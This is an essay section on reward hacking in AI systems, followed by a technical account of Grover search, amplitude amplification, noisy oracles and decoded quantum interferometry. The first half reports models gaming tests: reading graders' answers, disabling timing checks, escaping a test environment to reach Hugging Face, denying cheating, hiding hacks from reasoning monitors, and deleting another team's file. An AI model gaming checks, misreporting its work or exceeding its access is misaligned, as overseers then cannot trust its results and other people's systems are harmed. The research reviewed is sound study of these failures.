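Newer models have produced exploits that require real skill. METR, an organization that tests how well AI systems perform long technical tasks, describes one in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3 was asked to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Instead, it wrote code that traced back through the running software, found the answer that the scorer had already computed and returned it. The code also disabled the synchronization that the scorer needed for accurate timing, so it appeared to run almost infinitely fast. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше,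 ніж конкуренти* (2026) that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

Rates of gaming sometimes rise from one model to the next. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports a test in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program they could not beat fairly. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to hack the game in 36% of its runs, and the later o3 hacked it in 88%. o3 won no games fairly. Because the models had no honest way to win, the test can't show whether a model would cheat when honest work would also succeed.

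In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on tasks that have honest solutions. The four families of tasks are processing data, investigating logs, speeding up code and reconstructing damaged files. Each family has six steps, which models attempt separately or in chains. The shortcuts resemble flaws in ordinary test software. For instance, one log task leaves the grader's index of answers in a folder the model can open, and o3 copied the answers from it. A grader the model can't access checks whether the work is correct, and separate rules search the activity log for exploits, so a run can count as both correct and gamed.

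The table gives results for eight of the 13 models. The last column is for harder versions of the same tasks.

| Model | Tasks solved | Gaming, standard | Gaming, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
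| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of tasks, yet o3 gamed about one attempt in eight and Opus gamed none. Across all 13 models, the correlation between success and gaming is about 0.26, too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models. The lowest rates are imprecise because each model made only about 275 scored attempts. A rate of 0.6% means one or two incidents, and a model with no recorded incidents could still have a true rate as high as 1.3%.

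The hard versions help explain why capability and gaming don't simply rise together. They added data, decoys and tighter limits but left the available shortcuts unchanged. The median honest solution went from 12 tool calls to 23, and all 13 models gamed more. Thaman concludes that models turn to exploits when honest work becomes too complicated by comparison. If so, greater capability makes more exploits possible but also makes a given task easier to do honestly. Which effect is larger will depend partly on whether developers give better models harder tasks, as they generally do.

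### A training history that taught exploits

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had produced the second model from the first by reinforcement learning, mostly on problems with checkable answers. The second model gamed 32% to 170% more than the first in every pair. The increase was smallest in the pair whose first model had already learned from reasoning written by other models trained this way.

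These exploits were designed to be easy, so the increases probably came more from a willingness to cheat than from an ability to invent new tricks. The pattern across settings also supports this, since coding problems were a standard part of the training and gaming rose by an average of 301% in the three coding settings, compared with 43% in the five others. Ability still played some part, because several earlier models made too little progress on the data-entry task to have a chance to cheat.

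Thaman's benchmark shows a starker contrast between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an architecture and their initial training. V3's later training relied mainly on worked examples, and R1-Zero's on reinforcement learning. V3 gamed 0.6% of attempts and R1-Zero 13.9%. Thaman rightly treats this as an association, since the models' entire later training differed. Thaman also reports that the gap appears in all four task families, but that breakdown is hard to trust. It gives V3 rates of 0.4% to 0.8% per family, yet with roughly 70 attempts per family, a single incident would make the rate 1.4%.

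In a more closely controlled experiment at Anthropic, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues first trained a model on synthetic documents to make it better at reward hacking. They then gave it reinforcement learning in coding environments that Anthropic had used to train its products. When successful hacks passed 2% of episodes, the model's scores began to worsen on all six tests of misaligned behavior. According to Thaman's summary of the study, the wider effects included acts resembling sabotage. A second reinforcement learning run used the same environments but penalized hacking, and the misalignment scores did not worsen. The difference therefore came from which behavior the training rewarded.

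*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a replication with open models, found consistent hacking across a range of models and settings, but wider misalignment on only some tests. With a KL penalty, the model still learned to hack, while its written reasoning described a genuine attempt at the problem.

A faster optimizer could give a model this kind of history sooner, but only if the training tasks contain exploits that earn reward. The penalized run suggests that a developer who detects those exploits can prevent much of the damage without reducing training.

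### How much the task and its safeguards matter

The same model can game almost never or almost always, depending on the task. METR found that o3 gamed 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks. It gamed about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, and every run on one of those problems. One explanation METR suggests is that o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to bypass and may have drawn o3's attention to that option. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR used different supporting software for them. The real rates could be higher, because each of METR's two detection methods missed cases that the other caught when METR compared them on another model.

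Thaman tested a hardened version of the benchmark that protected the grading files, restricted which other files the model could read, randomized intermediate results and verified each step. Gaming fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Public benchmarks often lack these simple precautions. The drop of 5.7 percentage points is about as large as the gap in gaming rates between GPT-4o and o1 on the standard tasks, although Thaman expects hardening to help less as models find subtler exploits.

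Instructions are less reliable at preventing gaming. When METR told o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, o3 still gamed the task in most runs. When the prompt said the work would help scientists and have real-world consequences, o3 gamed 14 of 20 attempts. Asked afterwards whether one such plan followed the user's intentions, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. A short student project published by BlueDot repeated one of METR's tasks, and o3 gamed all ten runs. Adding one line that threatened disqualification for cheating reduced this to three out of ten. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues got gaming close to zero in the sales setting by forbidding the specific exploit, but this reduced gaming much less in the coding settings. It also requires a developer to know the exploit in advance.

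Agents also cheat more when they see that another agent's cheating was accepted. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. The agents knew that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, with no earlier submissions to see, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% did. After seeing an AI reviewer reject a cheat, 34% still cheated. The effect of exposure carried over to new problems, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When agents share their work, a search has to find an exploit only once for many agents to use it.

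A badly applied safeguard can hide gaming without reducing it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that accidentally penalized shortcuts in a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from the accompanying safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The model's reasoning failed to mention 11.2% of its reward hacks at the start of training and 36.4% by the end. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent.

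The 36.4% is the share of hacks that went unmentioned, not the share of tasks that the model hacked. If the 26% rise is a fair measure of hacking overall, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a similar run that Google used for comparison, the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. The affected run was small and was not used in any released model. Still, a developer who judged it by the model's reasoning would have thought that gaming was falling when it was probably rising.

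### Newer models that game less

Stronger models don't always game more. On Thaman's benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gamed the task in 3.9% of attempts, while the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did and solved slightly more tasks. OpenAI likewise describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as getting around controls.

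The widest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, each repeated five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

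GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable models on sale, gamed 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both gamed 4.1%, according to InternetUA, while Grok 4.7 gamed 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon gamed 8.0%. These developers all have access to large amounts of computing power and train by reinforcement learning, so differences this large probably come mostly from the details of training rather than from how much optimization each developer can do.

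Low rates of gaming on one test may not carry over to another. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that all five frontier models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute had cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. Models may also behave better when they recognize a test. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues occasionally saw models write that they might be in a test, and a model can notice this without writing it down.

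A low rate of gaming in single runs also doesn't guarantee a low rate after heavy selection. Suppose that a gamed run always gets the highest score and a developer keeps the best of 100 runs. If Astra's 0.8% rate applied equally to every scenario, the developer would select a gamed run 55% of the time. If all the gaming came from a single scenario, where the model cheated in 20% of runs, the developer would almost always select a gamed run in that scenario and never in the other 24, for an overall rate of only 4%. To predict the effect of more search, a developer needs to know how gaming is spread across tasks as well as its average rate.

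## Unstructured search: the quadratic speedup and its limit

Keeping the best of many runs is a kind of search, so premise 2 depends first on how much Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm can speed up search. It applies to unstructured search, in which a function returns 1 for one "marked" item out of N and 0 for the others, and evaluating the function is the only way to learn about an item. The items might be a language model's outputs, and the function might return 1 when an output's proxy score is above some threshold. A classical computer has to check the items one at a time, which takes about N/2 queries on average, while Grover's algorithm takes about 0.785√N steps.

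### Grover's algorithm on four items and on a million

Suppose there are four items and the function marks the third. The algorithm starts with a superposition in which every item has an amplitude of 1/2, so a measurement would return each one with probability 1/4. A coherent query then reverses the sign of the marked item's amplitude, which is called a phase flip. The amplitudes are now 1/2, 1/2, −1/2 and 1/2. A measurement would still return each item with probability 1/4, because squaring an amplitude removes its sign.

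The next operation, reflection about the mean, turns the difference in sign into a difference in size. It replaces each amplitude a with 2m − a, where m is the mean of all the amplitudes. Here m is 1/4, so the unmarked items go from 1/2 to 0 and the marked item goes from −1/2 to 1. A measurement now returns the marked item with certainty, whereas a classical searcher who made one query and then had to guess would be right only half the time. The reflection is the same whichever item the function marks, so building it doesn't require knowing the answer.

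With a million items, each amplitude starts at 0.001. The phase flip changes the marked item's amplitude to −0.001 and barely moves the mean, so the reflection raises that amplitude to about 0.003. The next iteration raises it to about 0.005. After 100 iterations it is about 0.2, which gives a 4% chance of measuring the marked item. A classical search that checked 100 items would have a 0.01% chance of finding it. The quantum search has the advantage because its amplitude grows at a steady rate and the probability is the square of the amplitude.

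The growth must eventually slow because the squared amplitudes always add up to 1. Boyer, Brassard and colleagues (1996), in *Tight bounds on quantum searching*, showed that after j iterations the marked item's amplitude is exactly sin((2j + 1)θ), where sin θ = 1/√N. Each iteration rotates the state by 2θ, bringing it to the marked item after about (π/4)√N iterations. For a million items, that is 785 iterations, after which a measurement has less than a one-in-a-million chance of failing. Further iterations rotate the state past the marked item, and after 1,570 the chance of success is below one in a million.

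Stopping early is slightly more efficient. With a million items, 583 iterations succeed about 84% of the time, and a searcher who restarts after each failure needs about 690 iterations on average. If the function marks t items instead of one, the number of iterations for near-certain success falls to about (π/4)√(N/t). A searcher often doesn't know t, so can't tell when to stop. Boyer and colleagues solve this by choosing the number of iterations at random from a range that grows by a fifth after each failure. When t is a small share of N, this takes at most about 2.25√(N/t) iterations on average.

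Each iteration usually runs the function twice. A reward model produces many intermediate values while computing a score, and if these stay in memory, amplitudes that should cancel no longer do. The machine therefore computes the score, flips the sign if the score is high enough, and runs the computation backward to clear those values from memory. By this count, 785 iterations require 1,570 runs of the reward model.

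### Amplitude amplification and maximum finding

Amplitude amplification extends Grover's method to searches where the possible outputs aren't equally likely at the start, as when a developer samples from a language model. If a procedure produces a wanted output with probability p, that output starts with an amplitude of √p, and Grover's rotation finds it in about π/(4√p) iterations. The procedure has to run as a quantum circuit, which for a language model means putting its random seeds into superposition. *Opening the Black Box Inside Grover's Algorithm* (Stoudenmire and Waintal, 2023) describes amplitude amplification as a Grover search over the seeds of a randomized method.

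Amplitude amplification would take about 785 iterations to find an exploit that a model produces once in a million outputs, while ordinary sampling would take about a million draws. Classical best-of-n can make a behavior at most n times as likely, but k iterations of amplitude amplification can make it up to (2k + 1)² times as likely, or up to 441 times for ten iterations.

All of this assumes that the developer has chosen a threshold score. Best-of-n doesn't need one because it keeps the highest-scoring item. Its quantum counterpart, a maximum-finding algorithm by Christoph Dürr and Peter Høyer, picks a random item and uses its score as the threshold for a Grover search. When the search finds a better item, that item's score becomes the new threshold and the search starts again. The early rounds are quick because many items beat the threshold. The algorithm spends most of its time on the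 last rounds, when few items do.

The average cost follows from Boyer and colleagues' bound. Each round lands on a random item among those that beat the threshold, so the item ranked r-th serves as the threshold at some point with probability 1/r. When it does, r − 1 items are better, and finding one of them takes at most about 2.25√(N/(r − 1)) iterations. Summing over all ranks, weighted by these probabilities, gives at most about 4.2√N iterations in large searches.

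| Task | Iterations | With a million items |
|---|---|---|
| Find one marked item with near certainty | 0.785√N | 785 |
| Find it by stopping early and restarting | 0.69√N on average | 690 |
| Find it without knowing how many there are | at most 2.25√N on average | 2,250 |
| Find the item with the highest score | at most 4.2√N on average | 4,200 |

Maximum finding does not show when it has reached the best output, but a developer who stops after twice the average number of iterations has at least a 50% chance of holding it. For a million outputs, that is about 8,400 iterations, or 16,800 runs of the proxy, compared with a million runs for classical best-of-n. This is about a 60-fold reduction, well short of the thousandfold reduction expected from √N alone, though the constants are upper bounds and the true number of runs may be lower.

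When maximum finding succeeds, it returns the same output that best-of-n would have picked from the same pool of seeds, so it is just as likely to select a gamed output unless the developer searches a larger pool.

### Why about √N queries are unavoidable

In *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* (1996), Bennett, Bernstein, Brassard and Vazirani proved that no quantum algorithm can search a black-box function much faster than Grover's. The proof compares two runs of the same algorithm, one where the function marks nothing and one where it marks a single item, y. To tell these cases apart, the algorithm must leave the machine in clearly different final states.

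The two runs begin in the same state. The operations between queries are the same in both runs and preserve the distance between states, so only a query can increase the distance between them. A query acts differently on the two runs only at item y, where it flips the sign in one and not in the other, so it can add at most twice the first run's amplitude at y to the distance. The algorithm has no information about where y is, and the squared amplitudes of all N items add up to 1, so the amplitude at y is at most 1/√N when averaged over every possible position of y.

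So each query adds at most 2/√N to the average distance, and T queries add at most 2T/√N. States that a measurement can always distinguish are √2 apart, and reaching that distance takes at least 0.71√N queries. With a million items and 100 queries, the average distance is at most 0.2. Its square is 4%, which is also the chance that Grover's algorithm succeeds after 100 iterations.

Zalka's *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal* closed the small remaining gap. It proved that, for any number of queries up to about (π/4)√N, Grover's algorithm has the highest chance of success that quantum mechanics permits. Better hardware or cleverer programming can't improve on it for a true black box.

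The proof leaves open whether a quantum computer could do better by using some known feature of the function. Bennett and colleagues stress that they ruled out fast quantum algorithms for hard problems such as satisfiability only when the algorithm treats the problem as a black box. Speedups far beyond quadratic exist, but they exploit structure in the input, as Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*.

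### Splitting a search among many machines

AI developers rarely run a large search on one processor. Best-of-n is easy to divide because each processor can draw and score its own samples, so k processors finish in 1/k of the time. Quantum search gains much less from extra machines. If k quantum computers each search N/k of the items, each needs about (π/4)√(N/k) iterations, so the time falls only by a factor of √k. Zalka proved that no other way of dividing the work does fundamentally better.

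With a million items, 100 quantum computers would each search 10,000 items in 78 iterations. That is ten times faster than one quantum computer, whereas 100 classical processors would be 100 times faster than one. The total number of quantum iterations across all machines rises from 785 to 7,800. *Asymptotic bounds on quantum partial search algorithm and its applications* (2026) reports a hybrid scheme that beats a standard way of running Grover's algorithm in parallel, but the improvement becomes negligible relative to the total as the search grows.

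This weakens premise 2 if elapsed time matters. Ten thousand classical processors could check a million outputs in 100 rounds. One quantum computer would need 785 iterations, so it would finish later even if each iteration took no longer than a classical query. A developer would need many quantum computers to get the same time advantage that one has over a single processor, and that advantage would shrink as the numbers of quantum computers and processors grew.

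### Which kinds of noise remove the speedup

A Grover search can also fail because its queries are unreliable. *Impossibility of a Quantum Speed-up with a Faulty Oracle* (Regev and Schiff, 2012) considers an oracle (the black box that answers queries) that does nothing with probability p on each call. The search alternates the oracle's phase flips with reflections, and two of either in a row cancel. When a query does nothing, two reflections end up side by side, and the steps that follow start to undo the earlier ones. The state then rotates away from the marked item until another failure turns it around. Progress becomes a random walk, which needs about N steps to cover the distance that steady rotation covers in about √N.

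Regev and Schiff proved that any quantum search with such an oracle needs more than pN/(10(1 − p)) queries, so no better algorithm can avoid this problem. If 1% of queries fail (p = 0.01), the minimum is about N/990. For a million items, that is about 1,010 queries, not far above the 785 that Grover's algorithm needs with a perfect oracle. For a trillion items, it is about a billion, compared with 785,000 for Grover's.

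The "impossibility" in their title applies to a speedup that keeps growing with N, so a constant-factor reduction in queries can survive. *Quantum Search with Noisy Oracle* (Rosmanis, 2023) considers harsher kinds of noise and describes a simple strategy of running Grover's algorithm for about 1/p steps, checking the result and starting again. This takes roughly pN queries when p is above 1/√N. At a 1% failure rate, that could be around a hundredth of the classical number, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

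Later theoretical work showed that the loss of the speedup depends on the form of the noise. Rosmanis showed that the speedup is also lost when noise erases or measures the registers holding the query. *Addendum to "Quantum Search with Noisy Oracle"* (Rosmanis, 2024) showed that noise on a single qubit can be enough. *Oracle Distillation* (Shen and Choi, 2026) found a case where an advantage survives even though almost every query contains an error.

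| Kind of noise | Quadratic speedup | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Whole query does nothing with fixed probability | Lost | Regev and Schiff |
| Query registers erased or measured with fixed probability | Lost, even if a flag reports each error | Rosmanis |
| One known qubit noisy both before and after each query | Lost | Rosmanis |
| One qubit noisy only before, or only after, each query | Survives | Rosmanis |
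| Every qubit independently noisy after each query, at a rate below about 0.05% | Partly survives, and almost fully at very low rates | Shen and Choi |
| Imperfect but reversible query | Survives | Regev and Schiff |
| Faulty circuit whose design is known | Survives with error correction | Regev and Schiff |

Shen and Choi's result is consistent with the older theorems, which mostly concern errors that affect the whole query at once, whereas independent errors usually damage only a small fraction of the qubits. Shen and Choi combine many deliberately weak queries into one clean query. Each weak query reveals little but leaves the errors correctable. The timing of the noise also matters, because their threshold for Grover search assumes that errors occur only after each query.

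Larger speedups are less fragile. *Quantum Advantage with Faulty Oracle* (Lolck, Mančinska and Paraashar, 2024) shows how to protect any quantum algorithm against the faulty oracle that Regev and Schiff considered. An algorithm that makes q queries to a perfect oracle needs roughly q³ queries to a faulty one. Any speedup greater than about cubic therefore survives, but Grover's is only quadratic.

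These theorems would usually not limit how much a quantum computer could worsen gaming, even though many rewards in AI are noisy. A reward model that overrates certain outputs is inaccurate, but it gives them the same wrong scores every time. For a search algorithm, it is a perfectly reliable function, so Grover's algorithm would find the overrated outputs with the full quadratic speedup.

An AI judge that samples its verdicts is more literally random. But a quantum computer could keep the query reversible by storing the judge's random seed in its own memory. The quadratic speedup then survives as long as the judge is usually right about each output. Error correction can handle hardware faults, with added overhead, because the proxy is a circuit that the developer knows. *Noisy Quantum Learning Theory* (2025) likewise notes that engineers may eventually build fault-tolerant oracles for database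 search, but predicts more difficulty for sensors that must interact with the outside world.

Human ratings and physical experiments do rule out the speedup, because Grover's algorithm must query the scoring function in superposition. A person can't rate a superposition of essays, and reading an essay and recording its score is a classical query.

### Does the speedup survive when the code is known?

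The proof that Grover's algorithm beats every classical search assumes that the function being searched is a black box. In practice, whoever programs the quantum computer has the function's code, and a classical programmer could use that code too. In a March 2023 preprint, *Grover's Algorithm Offers No Quantum Advantage*, Stoudenmire and Waintal used this point to argue that the generic advantage disappears once both computers receive the same circuit, so any claimed speedup has to be shown for the particular problem.

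Entanglement is the correlation that prevents a simple description of qubits one by one. Their technical contribution starts from the fact that Grover's algorithm has very little entanglement between iterations, because its state is then a combination of the equal superposition and the marked item. A classical computer can therefore store the state compactly. *Efficiency of classical simulations of a noisy Grover algorithm* (2026) reports the same limit on entanglement for any number of qubits, except for entanglement that builds up inside the oracle.

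Stoudenmire and Waintal's classical method needs to simulate only one query at a time. In one version, the computer calculates what share of inputs are solutions. It then fixes the last bit at 0 and repeats the calculation. If any solutions remain, it keeps the 0. Otherwise, it changes the bit to 1. It does the same for each remaining bit, so a search of about a million items takes around 20 calculations.

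But each calculation has to account for every input at once, which can take exponentially long. One commenter on the dispute pointed out that the preprint's method took 21 seconds on a 30-bit problem and 6.5 hours on a 40-bit one. If the two problems were comparable, adding ten bits made the method take about 1,100 times as long, while brute force would have taken 1,024 times as long.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied within days, in *Of course Grover's algorithm offers a quantum advantage!*, that the dispute was largely about the word "generic". Quantum theorists use it to mean that the algorithm works on any black box, and they had never claimed that Grover's algorithm beats the best classical method for every individual function. In his view, a method that reads the circuit solves the problem with no queries because it has left the black-box setting.

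Plain Grover search can be slower than the best classical algorithms, as it is for 3SAT. In 3SAT, the task is to find values for n true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Grover's algorithm takes about 2^(n/2), or 1.41ⁿ, steps, while according to Aaronson, the best classical algorithms take about 1.3ⁿ. At 100 variables, Grover search would need about 4,500 times as many steps as the classical method, even on a perfect quantum computer.

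A quantum computer can also speed up classical algorithms that are already faster than brute force. One well-known randomized method for 3SAT takes about (4/3)ⁿ tries for n variables, and amplitude amplification over its random seeds would cut that to about 1.15ⁿ. Stoudenmire and Waintal respond that this is still a Grover search over a smaller space. They add that classical programs already handle 3SAT problems with around 10,000 variables, so a quantum computer would have to be enormous to be useful.

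CircuitSAT is a better case for Grover's algorithm. The task is to find an input that makes an arbitrary circuit of logic gates output 1. Ryan Babbush, a researcher at Google, noted that nothing about the circuit is hidden from the classical computer. Yet experts strongly believe that a classical computer needs about 2ⁿ steps in the worst case for a circuit with n input bits. Grover's algorithm needs about 2^(n/2) steps, multiplied by a modest factor for running the circuit. Aaronson wrote in his lecture notes that nobody had found a classical algorithm even slightly better than brute force.

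The computer scientist Ronald de Wolf said that Stoudenmire and Waintal should change their paper's title unless they had a classical algorithm that solved general satisfiability problems in about 2^(n/2) steps. Such an algorithm would refute the strong exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture that brute force is close to the best that classical computers can do on these problems. De Wolf did not consider that impossible, but it would have been a major discovery.

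Waintal conceded much of this in his reply, which appears in Aaronson's *Xavier Waintal responds (tl;dr Grover is still quadratically faster)*. He agreed that the black-box speedup is real and named CircuitSAT as a problem where a speedup might survive even when the code is known. He said the paper's original title rested on a practical estimate that a quantum computer would overtake classical ones only on problems that took it tens of millions of years. That argument concerns hardware and error correction, not whether the quadratic speedup exists. *Physical Review X* published the paper in November 2024 under the milder title *Opening the Black Box inside Grover's Algorithm*.

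Aaronson and his allies were right about the theory, but Stoudenmire and Waintal's question is still worth asking about any particular proxy. Their simulation method probably poses little threat to a Grover search over a large reward model. Alex Meiburg, a student who helped Aaronson with his response, explained that the method is fast only when the oracle's circuit creates little entanglement, and that circuits for hard problems create a lot. The cases where it is fast tend to be ones that existing classical methods can solve.

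Developers have better ways to exploit a reward model's code than best-of-n. They can calculate how small changes to a model's weights would affect its score, and reinforcement learning uses this information to improve much faster than random guessing. A quadratic speedup over best-of-n may therefore not be a quadratic speedup over the best classical optimizer. Amplitude amplification could in principle speed up a classical method too, but only the part that consists of repeated tries. If a method already succeeds once in 100 attempts, about eight iterations replace those 100 attempts, a smaller reduction than when success is rarer.

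Sometimes a model can find an exploit from the code without searching, as o3 did when it took the finished answer from METR's scorer. Grover's algorithm could not have made that exploit much easier to find.

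## Speedups beyond quadratic and the structure they need

The quadratic limit applies to searching a black box. A quantum computer can factor large numbers far faster than a quadratic speedup would allow, because factoring reduces to finding the period of a function, and interference can reveal a period after very few queries. If proxies had a similar regularity, a quantum optimizer might find their flaws exponentially faster than a classical one.

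### A theorem about random inputs

In 2014 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis published a conjecture implying that, for yes-or-no questions, exponential savings in queries depend on special structure in the input. Turturean (2026) proved it in *A Proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture*. A non-public Anthropic model found the argument, and the proof checker Lean has verified it.

The theorem applies to any quantum algorithm that makes T queries to a string of N bits and then answers yes or no. For a proxy, the string could hold one bit for every possible output, set to 1 if that output scores above some threshold. The algorithm's probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the N bits. A query multiplies an amplitude by 1 − 2x, where x is one of the bits, so the amplitude changes sign if x is 1 and stays the same if x is 0. After T queries, each amplitude is a polynomial of degree at most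 T. Squaring the amplitudes to get probabilities raises the degree to at most 2T.

Turturean proved that any such polynomial has an influential bit unless the polynomial is almost constant. A bit's influence is the average squared change in the probability when that bit flips. If the polynomial has degree d and variance at least v over random strings, some bit has influence at least (v/d)⁷. This lower bound may be tiny, but it doesn't shrink as the string gets longer.

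A classical algorithm can therefore simulate the quantum one. It queries the most influential bit, substitutes the answer into the polynomial, and repeats with whichever bit is now most influential. Once the remaining polynomial barely varies, the algorithm outputs its average. The process can't go on for long, because the influences of all the bits add up to at most 2T at the start, and each query reduces that total on average.

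Turturean calculates that the imitation needs at most (4T)⁸ε⁻¹⁴δ⁻⁸ queries to estimate the probability to within ε on all but a fraction δ of strings. For a quantum algorithm with ten queries, and with ε and δ both set to 0.1, that is about 7 × 10³⁴, which is too large to be a useful practical guide. The bound matters because it grows only as a power of T. Doubling the number of quantum queries multiplies it by 256, whereas with an exponential gap every few extra quantum queries could double the number of classical queries. The theorem limits only the number of queries. A classical computer could still need an enormous amount of time to work out which bit is most influential.

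This leaves three ways for a quantum optimizer to beat the quadratic limit. The first is a larger polynomial speedup, such as a cubic or quartic one, which the theorem allows. A quartic speedup would reduce a trillion queries to a thousand.

The second is an input that doesn't resemble a random string. As Blanc and colleagues explain, the algorithms behind factoring rely on a promise, such as periodicity, that only a tiny fraction of strings satisfy. If a constant fraction of strings satisfied the promise, a classical algorithm could solve the problem on most of them with only polynomially more queries than a quantum one. *Distributional Variants of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture* (2026) extends the result to random strings in which ones are rarer or more common than zeros. But none of these theorems covers the kind of dependence between entries in a reward model's table of verdicts, where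 similar essays usually get similar scores.

The third is the most relevant to gaming because the theorem is about decision problems, while an optimizer has to solve a search problem. Blanc and colleagues note that the corresponding statement for search problems is false. Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry constructed a search problem that a quantum computer can solve with polynomially many queries, while every classical algorithm needs exponentially many, even though the function being queried is completely random.

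The candidates are codewords, which are long lists of symbols produced by evaluating a polynomial at many points. For each position in the list, a random function accepts some symbols and rejects the others. The task is to find a codeword with an accepted symbol in every position. Nearly every random function allows a solution, so deciding whether one exists is trivial, but finding one is hard for a classical computer. The quantum computer benefits from structure in the set of candidates rather than in the function.

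### Turning optimization into decoding

Decoded quantum interferometry (DQI), which Stephen Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a related idea to find good solutions when no perfect one is available. In a simple case, the optimizer is given m equations, each of which fixes whether the sum of certain bits is odd or even, and looks for a string of bits that satisfies as many of them as possible. A string's score, f, is the number of equations it satisfies minus the number it violates.

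Marwaha, Fefferman and colleagues (2025) describe the algorithm step by step in *On the Complexity of Decoded Quantum Interferometry*. Each equation adds +1 or −1 to a string's score f, depending on the sum of a particular set of the string's bits. If the quantum computer prepares a state that encodes this set and applies a Hadamard gate to every qubit, each string's amplitude takes the sign of the equation's contribution to its score. Starting from a superposition of the sets for all m equations adds these signs together, so each string's amplitude becomes proportional to its score.

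To favor good strings more strongly, the computer needs amplitudes proportional to a higher-degree polynomial in f. It gets them by superposing combinations of up to ℓ equations. For each combination, it calculates which bits appear an odd number of times, since the other bits cancel. It must then erase its record of which equations it combined, because keeping it would prevent interference. To erase the record without measuring it, the computer must work out the combination again from the bits that remain.

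This last step is a decoding problem. An error-correcting code adds checks to a message so that a receiver can use the pattern of failed checks to work out which few symbols were corrupted. In DQI, the combined equations correspond to the corrupted symbols, and the merged set of bits corresponds to the failed checks. The more errors a decoder for the code can correct, the higher the degree ℓ DQI can use.

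With ten equations and a decoder that corrects one error, DQI can make each string's probability proportional to the square of the number of equations it satisfies. A string that satisfies nine is then 3.2 times as likely as one that satisfies five. If the decoder corrects three errors, the probability can grow as the sixth power, and the ratio rises to 34. For large instances, a decoder that corrects errors in a share ρ of positions (up to one half) lets DQI satisfy an average share of

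1/2 + √(ρ(1 − ρ)).

With no error correction this is 50%, the same as guessing. Correcting errors in 10% of positions raises it to 80%.

DQI's main success is on a problem called optimal polynomial intersection. Arithmetic in this problem is modulo a prime number p, meaning that numbers wrap around to 0 when they reach p. Each of m points has a list of acceptable values, usually about half of the possible ones. The task is to find a polynomial with n coefficients whose values are acceptable at as many points as possible.

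The best classical method known to run in polynomial time, Prange's algorithm, chooses acceptable values at n of the points and finds the polynomial that passes through them. At every other point it has a 50% chance of success. If R is the ratio n/m, it satisfies a share (1 + R)/2 on average. For DQI, the relevant code is a Reed–Solomon code, which has a fast decoder that corrects about n/2 errors. Setting ρ to R/2 gives

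(1 + √(R(2 − R)))/2.

When R is 0.3, Prange's algorithm satisfies 65% of the constraints and DQI satisfies about 86%. When R is 0.5, Prange's algorithm satisfies 75% and DQI satisfies 93%.

These figures compare DQI with known classical methods, and a better classical method might exist. *A provable quantum advantage for approximate optimization via decoded quantum interferometry* (Kramer, Gil-Fuster and colleagues, October 2026) rules out an efficient one for a black-box version of the problem. This version groups the points into blocks, each with so many possible values that no algorithm could read through a list of the acceptable ones, so an algorithm has to query whether a particular value is acceptable. At R = 0.3, a classical algorithm can reach a score of 0.65 with a number of queries proportional to the number of blocks. To exceed 0.65 by any fixed amount with a constant chance of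 success, it needs more than polynomially many queries, even with unlimited computing time between them. DQI reaches about 0.857 with one coherent query per block, and a modified version can reach any score below about 0.958 on typical instances.

The proof depends on the black box. It is not known whether the ordinary problem, with its lists of acceptable values written out, is hard for every classical algorithm. Kramer and colleagues also cite experiments in which a classical random-walk method matched DQI's scores on fairly large instances, although its running time appeared to grow exponentially.

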